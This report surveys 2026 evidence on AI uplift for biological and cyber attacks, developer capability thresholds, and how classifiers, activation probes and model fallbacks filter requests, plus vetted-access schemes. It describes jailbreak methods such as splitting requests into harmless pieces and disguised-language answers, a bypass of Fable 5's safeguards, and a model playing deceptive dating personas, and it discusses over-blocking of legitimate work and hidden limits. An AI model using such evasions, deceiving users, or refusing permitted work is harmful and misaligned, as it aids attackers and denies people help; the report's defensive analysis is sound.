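Tests done entirely on a computer give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Participants with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

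Zhang and colleagues had results from experts without AI on four tests, and novices with models did better than those experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

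The models in this study came from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so progress in AI can't explain why the results differ. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people gave the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could work successfully with cells and DNA in the laboratory. An attacker may need correct answers to carry out a biological attack, but would still have most of the work left to do.

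Studies in which people write attack plans address this question somewhat more directly, although nobody carries out the plans. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without help from AI models available in summer 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to Gupta and colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues' own study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants with limited scientific training wrote plans for scenarios with at least 100 casualties. One group used a search engine, and a second used an AI model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in making a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness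 and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them.

The specialists rated the instructions in some of the plans written with the model as equal to an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material increase over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality text can add little to a plan if the user could have found similar material elsewhere or if the text doesn't address the hardest part.

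The Beam trial also concerned planning, in this case for reconstructing a known virus. It was small and found no statistically significant difference from Kimi K3. The report treats it as one piece of evidence among several, which seems right because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own small trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

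Carrying out a written plan in a laboratory could become easier if machines take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This is a single demonstration, and an attacker would still need access to such a robot, but it weakens the assumption that a lack of laboratory skill will always hold back a person with a capable model.

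### Why cyberattacks need different evidence

Cyberattacks don't require hands-on skills like those needed for lab work in biology. If a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, an unskilled person who controls it may be able to do the same. Testing the model alone is therefore a better way to measure uplift in hacking than in biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results of this kind. The two are the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the document, including tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. The newer model is therefore more capable, but the results don't measure how much more often a criminal would succeed with it, because nobody compared attackers who had the model with attackers who used something else. High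 scores also don't show how the model would perform against an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion about its model Astra in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. The company judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could increase both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. How much it does so depends on who gets access and how quickly defenders repair the flaws.

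### How thresholds turn evidence into duties

Developers can't wait for an exact value of expected harm before every release, so many have instead adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger safeguards must apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks, nine of which set such thresholds.

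The table gives the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it. Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then plans or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security controls |
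| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, across more uses; advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Effective safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development |
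| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release the model |

CB-1 and High describe more people succeeding with known weapons, so they mainly concern the first two terms of the formula. CB-2 and Critical are more about severity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes the same distinction for all the risks it tracks. High capability amplifies existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. The framework doesn't cover persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies.

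The two companies have also tied some of their baselines to a past year. OpenAI's High level compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in how much models help attackers from going unnoticed. But a model that crosses the threshold stays above it even after attackers can download something just as helpful.

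A company runs evaluations and consults experts, then decides whether its model has passed the threshold for these duties. No test result triggers them automatically. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to set the criteria for material uplift before a study begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

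Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2026 revision that changed its definition of novel weapons production to track the threat more closely. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow unilaterally. A threshold therefore constrains a company that takes it seriously, but the company writes the rule, judges whether it applies and can amend it. California now requires large developers to publish and follow such frameworks, but lets them define their own thresholds.

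### Acting before uplift is proven

Companies often add safeguards because they can't show that uplift is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, after they tested their new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They call the problem of when to act an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

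Part of the argument for precaution is that a trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory and published about six months later, by which time newer models had come out. Their trial was also too small to exclude a substantial effect. No one can run the decisive experiment, in which volunteers would try to make and use an actual weapon.

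Cyber capability can move even faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had. The early warning was correct by OpenAI's own standard, but that standard concerns what Astra can do, and meeting it doesn't prove that attackers have gained anything yet.

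The predictions that motivate precaution, however, have a mixed record. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of novices to succeed without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, and so was the predicted gap. Benchmark scores can also lead to overestimates, as the contrast between Zhang's results and Hong's suggests. And fewer and fewer models will pass a "cannot rule out" standard as they improve, so safeguards that began as a temporary precaution could become permanent without anyone showing that they were needed.

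Those safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work because it chose a wider safety margin. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that accepts such drawbacks on its own may lose business to a less careful one. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, partly to protect cautious companies from this disadvantage. Every developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing the next threshold. The proposal is mainly about keeping control of superhuman systems, but safeguards against misuse create the same commercial problem.

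The more damage an attack could do, the less evidence of uplift a developer should demand before adding a safeguard. In the invented example, higher success rates alone added two successful attacks a year. Suppose a safeguard would prevent both and cost legitimate users $5 million. If each attack does $10 million of damage, the safeguard is worthwhile only when the chance that the uplift is real exceeds 25%. At $1 billion of damage per attack, that threshold falls to 0.25%. This assumes that the safeguard works and that attackers have no good substitute for the AI, and either assumption may be wrong.

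On this reasoning, precaution is easy to defend for weapons that could kill thousands of people, even though the laboratory evidence of uplift is thin, but much harder to defend for phishing emails, where a developer can observe actual misuse and adjust. The same reasoning also gives developers a reason to relax restrictions when evidence or circumstances change. Anthropic has done this in one dual-use area by letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, although the model is better at hacking than the one it replaced.

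## How does a provider stop a harmful request as it arrives?

Developers who decide that a model needs stronger safeguards rely largely on software that must judge each request within seconds, with little information about the sender. For example, a user who pastes the code of a company's login page into a chat and asks for a program that breaks in through it may be a criminal or a tester the company hired.

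A provider can use up to four safeguards against a harmful request to a hosted model. The model may refuse because of its training. One classifier checks the request, a probe checks the model's internal activations, and another classifier checks the answer. If any of these checks detects a problem, the provider can block the request, give part of the answer, or pass the request to a weaker model.

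### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned from a large collection of text, the developer trains it further on requests it should decline and similar ones it should answer, rewarding responses that fit the developer's rules. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the model can base a refusal on everything it reads, including earlier messages and attached files.

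It also allows partial answers. The model might explain the login page's weakness and how to fix it, but leave out the program that exploits it. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic recommends this approach for biology and cybersecurity, where it thinks a flat refusal is rarely appropriate.

The same model follows the user's instructions and decides whether to refuse, so a user who misleads it about the purpose of a request can also stop it from refusing. A model may carry on even when it recognises harm, as Claude did when it played the deceptive dating personas. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind add separate detectors because they consider current refusal training too fragile to rely on alone.

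### Classifiers built from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes detectors of this kind. The developers write a constitution, a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. They use it to generate many artificial examples of both, add variations and a large pool of harmless text, and train smaller language models to tell the two apart. When a new threat appears, they can amend the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

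The January 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request, and the output classifier checked the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. The input classifier also checked for attempts to trick the output classifier. In the login-page case, an input classifier could detect only that somebody wants an attack program, while an output classifier could detect whether the model was writing one.

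*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes this system's successor, reports that the earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The paper also reports that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers by breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting an answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question.

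Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. Because the loss varied between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

They replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing power than the pair.

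### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses calculations the model has already made. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that a probe needs about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate classifier.

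Training a probe to classify an unfinished answer is harder than training it on finished ones, because each training exchange is labeled only as a whole. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph as partly harmful.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't raise an alarm. They then weight the training error at each position *t* in proportion to e^(*z_t*), where *z_t* is the averaged score. This penalizes confident false alarms heavily and gives little weight to positions with low scores.

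In their 2026 production system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The combination works well because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes, whereas two classifiers more often make the same ones.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier.

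Much of the fall in refusals from the original 0.38% to 0.05% seems to come from changes other than the new design, such as better training or different alarm thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the two-classifier system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038% without any probe. The probe's clearer benefit is that it reduces the computing needed.

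Google has also deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They read only the activations for the user's input, from a single layer in the middle of the model.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A user can submit about a million tokens of code that contain one harmful request. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because the averaging diluted the signal. Scoring a prompt by its most suspicious tokens avoids this dilution, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off an alarm. One probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

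The researchers chose a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts.

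| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short, open requests for attack help | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguises written by an AI model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

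The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, letting the probe decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. These methods did little against attackers who adapt to the filter. Determined experts still find jailbreaks, whichever combination of safeguards a provider uses.

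OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, but the first is broader. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology at all, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines any content that does. A biologist's work will nearly always reach the second stage, so how often the filter interrupts them depends largely on that stage's accuracy.

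### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Take an invented provider that receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, the results are:

**harmful requests caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5**

**harmless requests flagged = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000**

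The filter therefore flags about 10,000 legitimate requests a day along with 9 or 10 harmful ones. Perfect detection would catch only one more harmful request every two days, while halving the false positive rate would prevent about 5,000 false alarms a day.

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. The next table, also invented, shows two ways to add one.

| System | Requests the second stage reads | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
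|---|---|---|---|
| The filter above, alone | None | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| The same filter, then a second that catches 95% of harmful requests and clears 99% of harmless ones | About 10,000 | 9.0 | 100 |
| A looser first filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, then a second that catches 95% and clears 99.9% | About 500,000 | 9.4 | 500 |

Adding a second stage to the original filter lets more attacks through, because an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. Making the first filter flag requests more readily recovers most of this loss. Wrongly flagging one harmless request in 20 is acceptable at this stage, because a flag only sends the request for a closer look. The second stage then reads more requests, but still only 5% of all traffic, close to the share that Anthropic's probe escalated.

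Real systems will probably do worse than these figures. The calculation assumes that the second stage is as accurate on the requests it receives as on any others, but those requests are the ones that look most like attacks. Both stages could easily mistake a hired tester's request about the login page for an attack.

The rarity of attacks also affects where developers set the alarm threshold. In choosing theirs, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They also weighted it 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on harmless security questions, because they considered occasional false alarms on those questions acceptable. Their chosen probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

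Providers can tolerate more false alarms when an alarm doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses a conversation immediately after answering. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. That would be a lot of conversations to block wrongly, but these alarms only lead to further review.

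### What happens to a flagged request

To decide what its cyber classifiers should block, Anthropic divided requests into four classes when it relaunched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
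| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

Three requests about the same login page could fall into different classes. Writing a program to break in is high-risk, searching for ordinary weaknesses is low-risk, and repairing a known weakness is benign. The tester and the criminal would get the same treatment for the same request, because the classes describe the task. These classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element, so they would not have stopped the dating apps.

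Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only something that was harmless anyway.

When a classifier stopped a cyber request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Legitimate users could still get help, but attackers couldn't use Fable 5's special abilities. The newer Opus models work similarly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which could help someone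 copy its abilities, are not passed to another model.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Businesses that use Claude through the programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. For Fable 5, the interface also reports which classifier blocked a request. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself.

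Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including biology requests. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It applies only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, but a legitimate user who triggers one still pays. Cyber requests blocked before any output are free.

A provider can also limit the model's help without telling the user. Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in Fable 5's June 2026 system card, in which Anthropic said it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Hidden limits make it harder to find out what a filter blocks by trial and error. But a legitimate user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was incapable or the provider held it back. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic now handles requests about frontier model development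 by visibly switching to Opus 5.

OpenAI likewise combines several of these measures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life sciences model, covers trust-based access as well as safeguards in the model and the surrounding system.

A fallback protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has safeguards that stop the request. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Passing these requests to Opus 4.8 would therefore have done little to hinder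 an attacker, unless that model's safeguards stopped them.

The US government had nevertheless restricted Fable 5 over the report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier blocks help that weaker models could already give, and Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The cost to defenders and biologists

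Over-blocking affects some professions far more than others because the filters look for particular subjects. A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests would refuse 5,000 out of 10 million. If, hypothetically, biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all of those refusals, the filter would refuse one in 20 of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

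The clearest evidence of large-scale over-blocking comes from biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the tests reflected real use, most of the earlier fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months after launch.

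The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians, who could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Better classifiers can't completely solve this problem, because useful research may require the same work as building a weapon. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic defends its cautious launch by arguing that it would otherwise have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it weakens the longer the restriction lasts.

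In cybersecurity, most of the public evidence consists of individual complaints. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. The model found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work when the engineer agreed to the fix. A Russian news article, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), reports that safety filters have also obstructed investigations of real attacks. Anthropic classifies incident response as benign, so such blocks would be errors by its own standards.

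People who reverse-engineer the software in devices they own have met similar obstacles. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes refusals by Claude Code and one user's claim that OpenAI banned them for using its coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that the blocks were largely accidental and being fixed, and that the tool does not prohibit reverse engineering.

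These accounts show that over-blocking happens, but not how often. People who get the help they want rarely write about it, and an outsider can't easily check what triggered a block. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Like the 85% reduction in biology, this is a relative improvement and doesn't show how many legitimate requests the model still blocks. Separate false positive rates for biologists and security staff would be more informative. Anthropic recommends that safety tests measure refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones.

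Critics also argue that over-blocking puts defenders at a disadvantage. Techtipsy points out that criminals can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, while people who follow the rules have to work around refusals. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that some security researchers have made the same complaint about OpenAI's limits on its cyber models. Some defenders are already turning to other models. One security consultant told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware, and he used an open-weight model to find hidden commands in a gas monitor.

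This objection is strongest where criminals can download a comparable model, and much weaker for abilities that only a few hosted models have. Anthropic distinguishes flaws that other models can find from flaws they can't in order to separate these two situations, but its safety margin makes the separation less clear in practice.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer exemptions to verified professionals, but techtipsy objects to the conditions for Anthropic's cyber programme. Applicants have to wait several business days, provide identification and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be turned down.

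## Who may use the most capable models, and on what terms?

A filter treats a criminal and a hired security tester alike when they send the same request. To tell them apart, a provider needs information about the user that isn't in the request. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave vetted organisations access to hacking abilities that the companies withheld from the public, at least at first. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken steps towards vetting users in biology.

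### Ways to restrict access

| Lever | What the provider does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Keeps the model, or some work on it, from everyone | OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August |
| Staged release | Starts with a few users and adds others later | Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners first |
| Regional block | Refuses service in some countries | OpenAI doesn't offer vetted cyber access everywhere |
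| Identity check | Establishes who the user is | OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID |
| Proof of affiliation | Establishes which organisation stands behind the user | OpenAI reserves its most permissive cyber tier for approved organisations |
| Permission for one risky domain | Relaxes the filters on one subject and keeps the others | A security tester gets more help with hacking but not with virology |
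| Limits on tools and volume | Restricts what the model can operate, where requests come from or how many a user may send | OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from listed network addresses |

Withholding a model stops even people who would pass any check and then misuse it, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from benefiting, so developers tend to withhold models only briefly. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, it paused all work with the model unless that work met new security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

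A staged release can be short. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to members of its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets these organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to resell or share access. About two weeks later, Google opened the model to developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the cheaper of the two eligible subscriptions costs $20 a month in the United States. The restricted stage gave partners brief early access and Google more time for testing, but from mid-October the main barrier to getting the model was its price.

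### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has published more detail about its vetting than most providers. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes the company's plan, as of December 2025, to let only known groups use its latest models for security work.

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot blocked fewer requests from individuals who verified their identity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). They did so with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Researchers who wanted more permissive models needed an invitation. All users were still forbidden to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

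In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals applied on a web page and businesses applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). New tiers were open to people who could show they worked in cyber defence. The highest tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't keep, might face limits on such models. The company was especially concerned about customers who came through other firms' platforms, because it had less information about who they were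 and what they wanted.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced another specialised model in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant login methods. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

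In August OpenAI split the scheme, by then part of its Daybreak range of security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks such as penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives OpenAI's results for a set of high-risk requests, on subjects such as getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%. Blue therefore makes almost no difference to these requests, but the test covered attack techniques, so it does not show how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

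### The terms for Astra and its successors

OpenAI set tighter terms for Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported on 1 September that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power, even after a broad release. Two days later, some cybersecurity customers received Astra, with other paying customers to follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that users on the free and cheapest paid plans would get no access. OpenAI released the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, less gradually. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that several groups of paying users could use both on the day of release, 17 November.

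GPT-6 Cyber is more restricted. OpenAI rated it Critical and released it on 5 November to selected Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports a plan to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, but OpenAI still required separate approval at the end of the month. The table gives the terms on 30 November 2026.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
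|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
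| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on its own it has no effect on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says that a few may have it as an exception. A self-employed defender who passes every check therefore has to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the same safeguards the public gets.

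The checks have become stricter. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements. Passing all the checks does not guarantee approval, and approved users must turn on the reduced refusals, which are off by default.

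### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and keeps Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a restricted group. The first Mythos model reached selected organisations in spring 2026 through a consortium called Project Glasswing.

A public version with the same underlying abilities as the restricted one is a more tempting target than a weaker model. Anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards can use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose public and Red versions have different safeguards. The public model has less to unlock when the restricted model is a separate, specialised one. The Vanguard USA reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them.

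Other security professionals can get exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but they must give up zero data retention, a requirement techtipsy complained about. OpenAI treats vetted access and data retention separately, though a customer that wants both vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber and zero data retention has to set up an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic presented their approaches as opposites. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) describes OpenAI opening its scheme to vetted federal, state and local agencies in the United States, while Anthropic argued for slower and tighter control. The difference had narrowed by December: OpenAI now keeps its strongest hacking model for a small group, and Anthropic offers the public a version of its own. Some critics doubted that the early restrictions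 on Mythos were necessary. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*, they argued that open-source models could already do similar things and that the announcement looked more like marketing. If they were right, withholding Mythos achieved little. An early study, however, gave limited support to Anthropic's claims about the model.

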